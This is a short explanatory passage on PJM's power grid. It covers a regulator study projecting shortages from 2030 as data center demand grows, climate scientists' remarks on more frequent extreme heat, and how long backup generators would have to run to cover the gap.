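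Grid planners normally aim for a shortage on no more than one day in ten years. A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator found that PJM could miss that standard from 2030. In the study's worst case, shortages would occur on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times the target (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). This is one of several scenarios, and the new rules and power plants are meant to prevent it.

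Extreme heat could also become more common. Kim Cobb, a climate scientist at Brown University, told Wittenberg and Storrow that even a modest rise in average temperature makes heat extremes much more frequent. Richard Glick, a Democrat and former FERC chair, told Storrow that climate change was getting less attention than data centers and that the grid had to prepare for both.

Backup generators could cover some of the gap. But if PJM used them for four hours on each of 13 days, they would run for 52 hours a year, about five times as long as they typically run for testing.
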